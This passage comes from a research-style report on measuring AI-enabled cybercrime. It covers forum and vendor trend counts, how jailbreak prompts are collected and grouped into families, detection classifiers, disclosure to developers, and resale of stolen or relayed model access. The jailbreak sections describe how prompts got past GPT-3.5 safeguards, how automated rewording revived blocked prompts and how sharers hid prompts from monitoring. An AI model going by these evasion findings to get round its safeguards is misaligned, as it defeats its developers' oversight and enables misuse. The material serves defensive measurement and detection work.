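The relevant and irrelevant messages add up to 141,850, which matches neither the full collection nor the part that people had not labelled. About half of the roughly 9,000 messages that people labelled were relevant, compared with 70% of those that the classifier sorted. If the labelled sample was random, the classifier probably flagged far too many messages as relevant, but Arikkat and colleagues do not explain how they drew the sample.

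They also report that the 12 channels posted far more in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, but much of this growth is probably due to new feeds starting up. The four vulnerability-alert feeds, which supplied half of all messages, seem to have been active for only part of the period. Dividing each feed's total messages by its daily average gives between 51 and 283 days of posting, out of about 790.

### The Cambridge forum study: 808,526 threads and about 2,080 relevant ones

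In a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre study of crime forums, Hughes and colleagues began with a deliberately broad search. They included every thread on any board whose name matched one of their AI-related terms, and any other thread with at least one matching post. This produced 808,526 threads up to 10 December 2025, of which 97,895 dated from November 2022 or later.

A language model running on the team's own computers took four days to sort these threads. It flagged 2,603 as discussing AI-assisted coding or hacking, and roughly 80% of those, or about 2,080, were relevant. The relevant threads make up 2% of the threads since ChatGPT's release and 0.26% of the original collection.

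The model also had to give each flagged thread one of four finer labels, including one for AI changing how the writer worked and one for AI helping them overcome a barrier. It chose the wrong label almost every time. The team had found the prompt's results acceptable in a trial on 100 threads, but fewer than five of those had received either of these two labels. In the full run, the model gave the rarest label to only 106 threads, about one in 920. A team would have to label about 18,500 random threads to expect 20 examples. Running the model on a large batch and checking the threads it gives the rare label takes much less work, but won't reveal examples the model missed.

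The flagged threads were longer and more detailed than the rest, but Hughes and colleagues call them "wholly misleading" about how forum members use AI, because they suggest that coding is the main use. In the 600 threads that the team drew at random across forums, periods and topics, members mainly used AI for get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud, including mass-produced blogs and e-books sold for small sums.

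To count threads over time, the researchers used a topic model, software that groups texts with similar content. It produced 122 topics, 11 of them about AI. As a check, they looked at six AI boards on one forum and found that the model had not assigned 43.7% of the threads there to any topic.

The topic counts are therefore minimums. If the same share of threads is missing from every topic, a topic with 100 counted threads really has about 178. New products are probably the most undercounted, because the software needs at least ten similar threads to form a topic.

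### What the forum counts show up to July 2026

None of the 11 AI topics had more than 100 threads in any month up to December 2025, and WormGPT never appeared in more than about 25 a month. With numbers this small, a rise from 20 threads one month to 28 the next could easily be chance.

Discussion of criminal AI services has fallen since early 2024. Developers kept advertising new ones on most major forums until late that year, so interest seems to have declined before supply did. Much of the conversation moved to jailbreaking mainstream models, although forum users complain that the methods soon stop working. Threads about AI coding assistants and job losses became more common.

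A fall in discussion can also mean that a method has succeeded. Threads about generating articles with AI peaked early, then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues suggest that people shared tips while they were learning and stopped once the methods worked. This explanation is less convincing for criminal chatbots, because the researchers found no significant evidence that users had succeeded with them.

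The researchers later extended the collection to 10 July 2026, raising the total from 97,895 threads to 175,290. If all the extra threads date from the added seven months, the monthly average rose from about 2,600 to about 11,000. Hughes and colleagues neither present this fourfold increase as a finding nor explain it. It could reflect more discussion of AI, newly added forums or more complete copies of forums already in the collection.

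The researchers read the 2026 threads and found that forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale in January. Most used it to build ordinary software for an illegal business, such as a website, rather than malware. More people complained about AI-written projects that had become hard to maintain. Demand grew for AI "skills" and for services that remove watermarks from AI images. Members also talked more about phone farms, large sets of handsets that let one person run many accounts. The researchers still found no evidence that AI had transformed the hacking side of cybercrime.

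This later evidence is weaker than the earlier part of the study. The language model selected 548 of the 575 threads that the team read, so at most 27 came only from the keyword and stratified samples. A model set to select threads about AI coding will return many of them. The growing use of Claude has separate support, because a simple count of threads that mention it also rose rapidly in early 2026. The evidence for most of the other changes depends on the model's selection.

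### The steep rises that security companies report

Several security companies report much faster growth. The best-known figures come from KELA's *2025 AI Threat Report* (2025), Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) and a Flashpoint press release (2026). Muncaster's Infosecurity Magazine article, *AI-Powered Cybercrime Tools Surge on Dark Web* (2026), reports a fourth set from Halcyon, a ransomware research company.

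| Source | What it counted | Start | End | Reported rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KELA | Mentions of criminal AI tools | 1,632 in 2023 | 5,214 in 2024 | 219% |
| KELA | Mentions of jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots | 2,747 in 2023 | 4,167 in 2024 | 51% |
| Group-IB | New threads with an AI term in the title | 5,017 in 2019 | 23,621 in 2025 | 371% |
| Halcyon, in Muncaster | Posts mentioning AI crime tools | 38 in December 2025 | 1,486 in February 2026 | 3,810% |
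| Flashpoint | Mentions of AI in illicit discussions | 362,000 in November 2025 | Over 6 million in December 2025 | 1,500% |

Group-IB's figures show either a 371% surge or a three-year plateau, depending on the starting year. Its report gives 4,592 new threads for 2022, 24,084 for 2023, 26,134 for 2024 and 23,621 for 2025. Almost all the growth came in the year after ChatGPT's release, and the number fell by 2% between 2023 and 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Supercharges Attacks in Cybercrime's New 'Fifth Wave'* says the same research found roughly 300,000 messages every year since 2023.

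The 2025 count may be incomplete, because Group-IB's quarterly figures for jailbreak posts stop in September. If its yearly count stops there too, the full-year total at the same pace would be about 31,500, or 21% more than in 2024. The number of replies in 2025 was 12 times the 2019 figure, a rise of 1,099%, but Group-IB gives 1,199% in its press release.

Sellers began promoting WormGPT and FraudGPT in July 2023, so KELA had little to count in the first half of its first year. If all 1,632 mentions from that year date from the second half, the monthly average rose by 60%, from 272 to 435, rather than by 219%. The count also includes any post that names a tool, even a warning against buying it. KELA describes one such warning, from a ransomware group that mocked a seller of fake WormGPT access. KELA's later press release, *Cybercrime Hits Record Scale with 2.86 Billion Credentials Stolen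 in 2025* (2026), calls malicious AI cybercrime's "weapon of choice", but a count of mentions cannot establish how much criminals use it.

Halcyon's percentage is large mainly because it starts from a small number. In February, the 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets it monitored produced about 53 relevant posts a day. A dozen sellers whose bots repeat an advertisement four or five times a day could account for all of them. Cynthia Kaiser, who leads Halcyon's ransomware research, said sellers use Telegram bots as unstaffed shops and keep several channels as backups. The same advertisement may therefore appear in many places.

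Flashpoint's figures look less like steady growth when put in chronological order. Flashpoint's *AI and Threat Intelligence* reports more than 2.6 million AI-related posts over five months, which Enterprise Security Tech identifies as January through May 2025.

| Period | Flashpoint's count | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2025 | Over 2.6 million | About 520,000 |
| November 2025 | 362,000 | 362,000 |
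| December 2025 | Over 6 million | Over 6 million |
| January to June 2026 | Over 22 million | About 3.7 million |

If the counts are comparable, activity fell before December, rose more than sixteenfold that month, and then dropped by about two-fifths. Flashpoint interprets the December increase as a shift from experiments to working criminal systems. A spam campaign, a new source or a change in the search terms would explain the jump more easily. Flashpoint mentions "high-density spamming" in its report on the first half of 2026.

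In that report, the company also argues that criminals are moving their AI work to private computers, where it is harder to observe. This may be true, but it makes the counts hard to interpret. If analysts read a rise in the counts as more use and a fall as better-hidden use, no result could show that use had declined.

The two most dramatic claims also conflict on timing, since December 2025 is Flashpoint's highest month and Halcyon's lowest. The same wave of criminal adoption could not have both peaked and barely begun that month, so each company was probably picking up changes in its own sources. Forum members' adoption of Claude makes a real increase in early 2026 plausible, but neither figure reliably measures its size.

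Other security companies describe slower change. ReliaQuest observes that criminals now discuss specially built "dark" models less often, which agrees with the Cambridge study. Trend Micro, reviewing the market at the end of 2025, predicted that criminal AI would improve in 2026 but not "explode". Sophos reports that only a limited number of criminals have added generative AI to the tools they use for deception. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) describes adoption as widespread but uneven. Rapid7 (2026) considers the demand real but warns that the market is volatile and heavily exposed to hype.

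### How the different counts can all be correct

Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. The Cambridge study found less talk of criminal AI services, while Group-IB counted threads with any AI term in the title. Group-IB counted far fewer posts that contain or sell jailbreaks, little more than 200 over seven quarters. *Dark AI* (2026), by the Russian security company BI.ZONE, classifies more than 77% of some 7,400 underground posts about AI as attempts to get around the restrictions on public models. BI.ZONE also reports that AI-powered attacks came up only occasionally before 2025, although Group-IB found 24,084 new AI threads in 2023 alone. The two companies must have used different sources, different definitions or both.

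Measured volume and growth also depend on whether threads or posts are counted. Group-IB's 23,621 new threads in 2025 received 298,231 replies, so counting posts gives a total almost 14 times as large as counting threads. In 2019 the posts total would have been only six times as large, because threads were shorter. Between those years, the number of threads rose by 371% and the number of posts by 977%.

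A count also needs a denominator, the total number of messages it comes from. Suppose a company finds 1,000 mentions of AI in a million messages one year, and 3,000 in six million the next. Mentions have tripled, but their share of messages has halved, from 0.1% to 0.05%. KELA's report gives no total for either year, and the Cambridge study reports threads per month without the total number of forum threads. Members of those forums complain of falling traffic, so some of the decline in talk of criminal chatbots may reflect quieter forums. This can't be the whole explanation, because other AI topics grew on the same forums.

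Adding channels can create a trend by itself. If a team reads 100 channels with two AI posts each per month, it finds 200 posts. If it then adds 20 channels devoted to AI, with 100 posts each, the total rises to 2,200, an increase of 1,000%, even though nobody has changed what they post. A company has good reason to add such channels when its customers start asking about AI.

News coverage affects the counts too. Replies in Group-IB's data peaked in 2023, which the company connects with the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with growing public concern. Hughes and colleagues found that forum discussions of using voice cloning and deepfake video to deceive companies were mostly about reports in the security press. A security company's warning can therefore become a news story, then a forum thread about the story, then another mention in the company's next report.

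Chatbots may have written some of the posts. The Cambridge researchers describe forum members who use chatbots to write long explanations of basic security concepts, because frequent posting improves their reputation. Some forum owners have also installed chatbots that expand on items from news feeds. When an item is about AI crime, the chatbot's post can be counted as criminal discussion of AI. Nobody has published an estimate of how many mentions arise this way.

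### Producing a defensible trend

An invented example shows how much the result can depend on these choices. A team's classifier flags twice as many messages in April as in March, but the team also started reading some new channels in April. The channels it read in both months produced 1 million messages in March and 1.2 million in April.

| What the team counts | March | April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
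| Flagged messages, all channels | 11,000 | 22,000 | +100% |
| Flagged messages, same channels in both months | 11,000 | 15,400 | +40% |
| Relevant messages, estimated from a random sample | 990 | 1,386 | +40% |
| Relevant messages after merging copies | 600 | 630 | +5% |
| The same, per million messages collected | 600 | 525 | −13% |

In the last two rows, the number of distinct relevant messages rose slightly, but their share of all conversation fell. The team should publish both figures, because a wave of unrelated spam would lower the share even if the number of relevant messages stayed the same.

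A team that wants others to rely on its trend should follow these rules:

1. Define the unit (threads, messages or mentions), publish the search terms, and count offers separately from requests and discussion.
2. Compare only channels that the team could read throughout the period, and show new channels on a separate line.
3. Give the total number of messages collected in each period.
4. Use the same classifier and keywords for the whole period. If either changes, run the new version on the old messages too.
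5. Have people check random samples of both flagged and unflagged messages every month, and publish the margin of error.
6. Merge copies of the same advertisement, and count the accounts that posted it as well as the messages.
7. Count an unrelated product, such as stolen card numbers, in the same channels. If it jumps in the same month as AI goods, the collection has probably changed.
8. Mark product launches, major news stories and waves of Telegram bans on the chart, and repeat the count without posts that only pass on news.
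9. Exclude known forum bots. Software that claims to detect AI-written text makes too many mistakes to remove the rest, so check whether a few very active accounts explain the rise.
10. Show every month or year, not just the first and last. A series that begins before ChatGPT should also give the change since 2023.

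## Tracking shared jailbreak prompts

Threat-intelligence teams mostly track things that stay the same when criminals copy them. A malware file has a hash, a stolen card has a number and a fraud server has an address, so two teams can tell whether they have found the same one. A jailbreak is ordinary language that anyone can reword without losing the idea, and changing even one comma gives the text a new hash. It may also work only on certain versions of a model, and an update can make it useless.

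Many people who share jailbreaks are hobbyists or researchers, and their activity is not evidence of crime. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a user survey, found that people jailbreak chatbots to explore their limits, for entertainment, or to get information the chatbot has refused to give. The survey's figures imply that about a quarter of its chatbot users, 228 of roughly 900, had tried it. *RICoTA* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) collected 609 prompts from chats in which users of a Korean forum tested a social chatbot or played games with it. The users had posted these chats themselves.

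### From posts to families of prompts

A team first has to collect candidate prompts. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) relied largely on labels that users had added, such as a "jailbreak" tag on a Reddit post, and then reviewed the extracted prompts by hand. For each candidate, a team should save the full text, the place and time of the post, the account, any model version it names, and the replies, which often discuss whether the prompt works.

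The same jailbreak can appear with many questions attached, so the next step is to separate the reusable part from the question. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) used a small commercial language model to do this, with 95% accuracy. Software can then merge exact copies while recording where and when each one appeared.

Finding near-copies requires a measure of similarity. The Levenshtein distance between two texts is the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. A common similarity score is 1 minus this distance divided by the length of the longer text. Two prompts of 2,000 characters that are 600 edits apart score 0.7.

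Shen and colleagues compared every pair among 1,405 jailbreak prompts and linked those with a similarity score above 0.5. They then used software to identify 131 families of prompts, each with many links inside it and few to other families.

This method detects copied wording but not copied ideas, so a translation or a thorough rewrite will start a new family. The number of families therefore overstates how many new ideas are in circulation. Grouping by meaning can mix jailbreaks with harmless prompts, because most jailbreaks are close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, as Shen and colleagues found. With either method, an analyst should read a few prompts from each large family and merge or split families where necessary.

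The earliest post a team finds shows only that the jailbreak existed by that date. Web archives can establish an earlier date. Piet and colleagues recovered 188 snapshots of a defunct website where users had voted on jailbreaks. To model popularity, they treated the day a prompt's net votes peaked as its starting date. For measuring how quickly a team finds new jailbreaks, the first snapshot containing the prompt is a better starting date, because using the peak would underestimate the team's delay.

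Even after these steps, the number of jailbreaks depends on the definition. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 unique prompts from what appears to be a larger release of the Shen collection. They discarded 1,036 from one website because each was a story written for a single purpose, then checked the rest. The paper reports 900 confirmed jailbreaks that work with any question, although its categories add up to 938. By either count, about a third of the prompts that users had labelled as jailbreaks were reusable.

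### Testing in a controlled setting

The model's developer is best placed to test a candidate jailbreak. It can run the exact version that customers use, keep harmful answers inside the company, and see whether a separate filter would have blocked them. An outside team that tests prompts through an ordinary account may lose the account and may not know which version answered.

Piet and colleagues describe an automated test that a developer could adapt. It takes ten questions that the model normally refuses, each about a different type of harm, and puts them into the candidate prompt. Other software checks the answers, and the candidate counts as a jailbreak if the answers cover at least five types of harm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method missed 4.1% of jailbreaks. The researchers used a small open model, so a prompt that counts as a jailbreak in their test may not work on a leading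 commercial model.

A good test also includes the same questions without the jailbreak. Shen and colleagues did this with GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, using questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's rules restricted. The model answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak and 69% with one. For questions about illegal activity, the rate rose from 5% to 52%. For political lobbying, it fell from 97% to 90%, because some jailbreaks gave the model a role that didn't suit the question.

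Each question needs several attempts, because a model can refuse once and answer the next time. Even after fifty failures in a row, the true success rate could still be almost 6%. The result should always include the date and model version.

### The prompts of 2022 and 2023

Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts, covering December 2022 to December 2023, from 14 sources: three Reddit communities, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. Of these prompts, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks. This share is far higher than on crime forums because the researchers chose places where people share prompts.

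Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 79% posted only one. Another 28 stayed active for more than 100 days and shared about nine each. One Discord user refined and shared 36 prompts over 250 days, quickly adapting them to newer models. A small team could start by following persistent accounts like these.

About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families appeared in two sources and lasted 42 days from first post to last. The larger ones averaged seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt a jailbreak once it proves effective, but family size alone would produce some of this difference. If people post at random times over 300 days, the average gap between the first and last posts will be 100 days for two posts and about 270 days for 20.

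Prompt families usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later, so a team that watched only websites would have found them about three weeks late. One family took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of each month's jailbreaks until August 2023, but from September, websites supplied more than 75%. Some of the websites' growth may reflect stories that users had tagged as jailbreaks, because the largest source in the original collection was the website whose single-purpose stories Piet and colleagues discarded.

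The tests on successive versions of GPT-3.5 are the most useful part of the study for judging how long jailbreaks keep working. The table shows the share of restricted questions each version answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% | 64% | 100% |
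| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% | 61% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% | 16% | 87% |

The June update made almost no difference, while the November update stopped most of the prompts. By then, the model was less likely to answer a question with a typical jailbreak added than the same question asked directly. It also refused a simple sum when the researchers attached some of the failed prompts, apparently because it had learned to recognise the jailbreaks regardless of the question.

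Small automated changes to the wording weakened that protection, raising the best prompt's success rate from 48% to as much as 86%. It usually took fewer than ten attempts to improve on a prompt's original rate. A team should therefore not record a whole family of prompts as ineffective just because its best-known version has stopped working.

Popularity was also a poor guide to effectiveness, so a collector who saved only the most popular jailbreaks would have missed some effective ones. In a random sample of 129 prompts from small families, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time against the March version, and half of those came from Discord. Three prompts from the small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November.

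### Recognising an unfamiliar jailbreak

Classifiers can find jailbreak texts that nobody has tagged, but most of their training examples are old. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BERT on the Shen collection and 78 jailbreaks from another study. When the test set contained the same kinds of jailbreaks as the training set, the model missed an average of 1.7% of them.

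To simulate the arrival of a new kind of jailbreak, the researchers removed one kind from the training data and tested the model on it, doing this for five kinds in turn. The model missed none of the jailbreaks in two kinds, 4% in two others and 8% in the most distinctive one, an average of 3.2%. The two kinds it caught completely had similar kinds in the training data.

The real drop is probably larger. Software sorted most of the jailbreaks into kinds with just over 80% accuracy, so the training set probably still contained some examples of each "unseen" kind. All the examples also date from 2023 or earlier. The 1.7% figure may also be too low, because a random split can put near-copies from one family in both the training and test sets.

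False alarms are a bigger obstacle for a monitoring team. Judging by the published scores, the model wrongly flagged about 1.6% of ordinary prompts. If one text in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about 6% of the flagged texts would be jailbreaks. The model would also be little help with a message that advertises a jailbreak without including it.

Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on a month of data from early 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept the share it missed at 0.3%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and people had to label only the first month of data.

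These results depend partly on a simulation. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data are repeated draws from 76 texts. The researchers sampled these texts according to votes on the defunct website and did not observe how often people used each one. Retraining worked because the wording changed slowly in 2023, and it could fail if jailbreaks now change much faster.

### Shorter lives since late 2024

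Forum users describe much faster change. In the posts that Hughes and colleagues read, users reported early successes, but frustration was widespread after late 2024. They complained that jailbreaks for mainstream chatbots were increasingly hard to find and usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many said that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, had lighter restrictions than its US competitors. In the first half of 2026, jailbreaking was still a major concern on the forums, and the methods had become more elaborate.

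Nobody measured these lifetimes, and people may be more likely to post when a jailbreak fails than when it keeps working. The March and June tests of GPT-3.5 are a better comparison for "a few days" than the 240 days for which one highly effective prompt stayed online in 2023, because a prompt can remain on a website long after it stops working. In those tests, many jailbreaks still worked after an update more than three months later, so the forum reports suggest a large change.

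Jailbreaks often stop working soon after they are posted, so developers need to test them quickly. Suppose jailbreaks work for an average of seven days and have the same chance of failing each day. A developer that tests them one day after posting will find 87% still working, but only 24% will still work after ten days. A low success rate in a late test therefore doesn't show that the prompts never worked.

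Forum users increasingly share well-established jailbreaks for open models that they run on their own computers. A downloaded copy changes only if its owner replaces it, so a jailbreak for that copy keeps working. Teams should count these prompts separately. Otherwise, old prompts for old models will accumulate, and the number of "working jailbreaks" will rise even if the leading commercial models are becoming harder to break.

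The places where people share jailbreaks have changed too. Reddit banned its main ChatGPT jailbreak community in December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The community had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it and more than 229,000 when it closed. Reddit cited a rule that usually covers interference with the site, but users could only guess at the specific reason. Some members moved to Discord, which is harder to monitor. X also announced terms that prohibit jailbreaking from 15 January 2026.

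The ban would have sharply reduced any count of jailbreaks on Reddit, but it can't explain the complaints on crime forums, which began about a year earlier.

### Better safeguards or better secrecy?

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards make it harder for novices to use AI for crime on a large scale. The move to open models supports this. Those models are slower and generally much less capable, and they need powerful hardware, so people who could easily get around the restrictions on better models would have little reason to switch. The GPT-3.5 tests also show that a single update can disable most public jailbreaks.

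But the same complaints would appear if skilled people had kept their best work off the open forums that Hughes and colleagues studied. In 2023, Discord users were already asking each other not to repost their prompts. Criminal services also have their own prompts, including the 182 that Lin and colleagues recovered. A researcher who hopes to earn Anthropic's bounty for a new jailbreak also has a good reason not to post it.

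Each of the two explanations makes the other more likely. If developers quickly block any jailbreak that becomes public, people who want to keep using one have to hide it. The forum evidence is therefore good evidence that people who depend on free, public jailbreaks now find it harder to misuse the leading models. It provides very little information about small groups that develop their own jailbreaks.

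Some users may also have stopped looking for jailbreaks because they don't need them. Hughes and colleagues observe that experienced coders use chatbots for routine work they previously did with search engines and reference sheets, and the models rarely have a reason to refuse such requests.

Prices could help distinguish between these explanations. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for fake nude images of real people, since a higher price may mean safeguards have made the images harder to produce. A team could do the same for jailbreaks, although greater demand would also raise the price. A developer could get stronger evidence by testing prompts from private groups. If those prompts keep working for months while public ones stop working within days, secrecy is protecting them.

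### What a public prompt proves

A public prompt proves that an account posted the text in a given place by a given date. It doesn't identify the author, who may have posted it somewhere else first, or show that the prompt works. Upvotes and enthusiastic replies suggest that other people have tried it, but those people may have used an older model or asked a question that the model would have answered anyway.

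A count of attacks found online cannot serve as a count of working ones. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) illustrates this with a type of attack related to jailbreaks, in which someone puts instructions on a web page to influence any AI system that reads it. In the paper's tests, injections found on real pages succeeded in 4.2% of trials with small models and 0.6% with closed commercial models. These percentages don't apply to jailbreaks.

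Evidence that people use jailbreaks has to come from conversations with a model. Piet and colleagues looked for jailbreaks among roughly 19,700 requests sent to a public chatbot service in 2023. They ran the requests through a small open model and read the 1,200 that produced a harmful or offensive answer. Only 54 of these, about 0.3% of all the requests, contained a jailbreak. The rest produced such answers without one, so even a complete record of jailbreaks would miss much of the misuse of a weakly protected model.

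Those 54 requests still don't prove harm. Some senders may have been testing the chatbot, and the data doesn't show what any of them did with the answers. To connect a public prompt to a crime, an investigator would need to find the prompt in a suspect's conversation and then show that the suspect used the result.

### Getting finds to the developer

Some developers look for public jailbreaks themselves or pay vendors to do it, as Anthropic does. Others learn about them from researchers, which can be unreliable. Shen and colleagues sent their findings to four model developers and the largest prompt-sharing website in their study. When they submitted the paper, LMSYS was the only developer that had acknowledged the report, though they say the website's security team was investigating. Developers that didn't respond may still have acted. OpenAI's November 2023 version blocked most of the prompts,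 but the paper doesn't establish whether the report contributed to that.

A useful report gives the developer the complete prompt through a private channel, with the date and place of the first known post, the model version it targets, and any known variants. It should separate what the team observed from what the poster claimed. If someone has tested the prompt, the report should include the number of attempts and the results without the jailbreak. The team should also explain how it obtained the prompt, because a developer that acts immediately on a prompt from a small private group may reveal that an outsider is reading the group's posts.

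Anthropic's bounty programme gives its top reward for a new jailbreak, so a team that copies a prompt from a public forum shouldn't expect to qualify. Some of the team's finds may be too narrow for a bounty but still worth fixing. The team should report these through the developer's ordinary security or safety contact, without waiting for a decision on payment.

After releasing a fix, the developer should retest the original prompt along with reworded versions. It should also check that the model still answers ordinary requests, because a fix can make the model refuse harmless ones, such as adding two numbers, and may not make it much safer.

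## Tracking stolen and resold access to AI models

Unlike a jailbreak, a stolen API key is a fixed string that belongs to one customer, who can cancel it. Of the AI goods sold underground, stolen access is therefore the most like a stolen card number, and probably the one that existing methods track best. But much of the resale trade involves free trials, shared subscriptions and relay servers, and many of its customers are ordinary people who can't buy the leading models where they live.

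### What sellers offer

| Type of access | Trace in channels | What the provider sees | Legal position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen API key | The key itself, or an offer of keys | A customer's usage jumps, often from new locations | Crime |
| Account hijacked with malware | Login data in stolen files, or an offer of accounts | A logged-in session moves to another device | Crime |
| Abused free trial | Offers of new accounts or cheap credit | Many sign-ups from a few addresses | Breach of terms, and possibly fraud |
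| Shared subscription | Offers of a place on an account | One account in use in several places | Usually a breach of terms |
| Relay service | A price list and a web address | Many people's requests through a few accounts | Depends on where the access comes from |
| Hijacked cloud account or server | Often nothing | A new AI service on an old account, or nothing if the thief runs their own model | Crime |

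Relay services are the hardest to classify because their operators can get access by any of the other methods. *Signing in without actually signing in*, a report by Okta, which sells login security, treats the sale of stolen keys and login data as clearly illegal. Okta's companion report, *Free tokens for sale*, covers discount services that break AI providers' terms, often by exploiting free credits. Both kinds of service can look the same to a buyer, and Kirk (2026) notes in *Inside the underground market for AI access* that some customers may not realise they are breaking any rules.

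Many buyers simply want a model they can't otherwise get. Users in China often have no direct access to the leading US models, because the providers don't serve the country or the authorities block them. Okta found that Chinese-language offers appear more numerous and much larger in scale than English-language ones. A count of all offers of resold access would therefore include many that have little to do with cybercrime.

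Abuse of free trials is easier to see from the provider's side. Okta examined an AI video company's sign-up records and found more than 105,000 automated attempts from 251 internet addresses. The technical report dates these attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, or about 90 a day, while Kirk puts them in a single month, or about 3,500 a day. Until Okta resolves the difference, the figure is good evidence that the abuse exists but is of little use for estimating its rate.

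### Google's findings

In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told the Financial Times that the hijacking of AI access had increased markedly that year. The Chinese technology site IT之家's account of the interview, *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), reports that Google's researchers found dark-web markets selling access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. The most expensive ChatGPT and Claude plans cost up to $200 a month, which a 97% discount would reduce to $6.

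Some sellers promise to replace a banned account for free. Gizmodo's *There’s a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* describes Telegram sellers who offer round-the-clock support, refunds and bulk discounts.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes the report's finding that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the thieves. In several cases the victim had never used the AI service. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, explains that the thieves had switched it on with stolen cloud credentials.

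Google observed that some criminals now specialise in stealing access and others in reselling it. The resellers pool stolen keys in gateways and sell subscriptions. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes one gateway that charged about $60 a month for unlimited use and left a victim company with almost $1 million in costs. The operator would need more than 16,000 monthly subscriptions to earn that much, so the victim's loss is a very poor guide to the seller's income.

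Companies usually call in Mandiant after a serious incident, so these losses are probably far above average. But the cases do show that a provider or customer could notice the theft quickly. In one, the thief made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or about 17 a second.

Some customers for resold access are spies. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two groups linked to China that used publicly available software to get access to AI models. One tried to automate the registration of premium accounts, and the other pooled accounts from several providers behind a relay. The report recommends that providers look for signs of relay software in their network data.

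### Relay services that deliver a different model

Buyers of relay access may not get the model they pay for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to commercial models in restricted regions without disclosing where they get it.

The researchers found the shadow APIs through published research code. Among 2,113 papers with code from two 2024 AI conferences, they identified 92 projects that used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one shadow API. They then used snowball sampling, searching GitHub for other projects that used the same web addresses, collecting any new addresses, and repeating the process until they found no more.

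The search found 17 services used in 187 research papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished their paper. They are concerned that neither authors nor readers can tell which model produced the results, though they do not treat using such a service as misconduct in itself.

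They then tested three popular relay services across 24 combinations of service and model. Their main test, fingerprinting, sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.83%) failed this test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from the official model's. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's official API but only about 37% through the relays.

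A failed fingerprint test doesn't prove that the seller substituted a cheaper model, because the method is probabilistic and an unstable service can also give odd answers. Zhang and colleagues count a result as evidence of substitution only if the answers match those of another specific model. They chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may differ for the other 14, or for services that advertise mainly to criminals.

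Substitution also affects the evidence on jailbreaks. In the same study, harmfulness scores for models accessed through the relays ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high. A forum user who reports that a jailbreak works on a particular model may have tried it through a relay that was running a different one.

### Free access turned into an API

*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured another source of cheap access. Many providers let people use a model for free on a website or in an app. "Freeloading" software turns that free use into an API that other programs can call, which violates the provider's terms.

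The researchers began with 100 GitHub projects, of which 76 fitted their definition. Two people independently judged 70 of the 100, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.919. An automated search for similar code then brought the total to 513 projects, with 1,588 separate routes to 64 AI services. About 19% of these routes could select or switch between accounts, which lets an operator combine several free allowances.

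Of the projects, 93% date from 2026. That suggests rapid growth, but some older projects may have disappeared before the search, just as a history built from open Telegram channels leaves out those that have closed. Interest was also concentrated, with ten projects receiving 89% of all the stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like or want to follow.

Of the 62 services whose terms were available, 58 explicitly prohibit at least one of the practices involved, and 50 restrict redistribution. Hou and colleagues left out routes that rely only on paid subscriptions or developers' API keys, so their figures don't measure the trade in stolen keys. They also counted software projects rather than sales, and anyone can download a project and run it privately without posting in a channel.

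### What prices can and cannot indicate

Advertised discounts vary widely. The smallest in the table comes from Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*, which describes a marketplace for hijacked access.

| Offer | Discount on the official price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Access to leading models on dark-web markets | Up to 97% | IT之家 |
| Relay that charges 5–15% of the official rate | 85–95% | Okta |
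| Grey-market subscriptions | 70–90% | Okta |
| Marketplace for hijacked access | 40–60% | Techzine |

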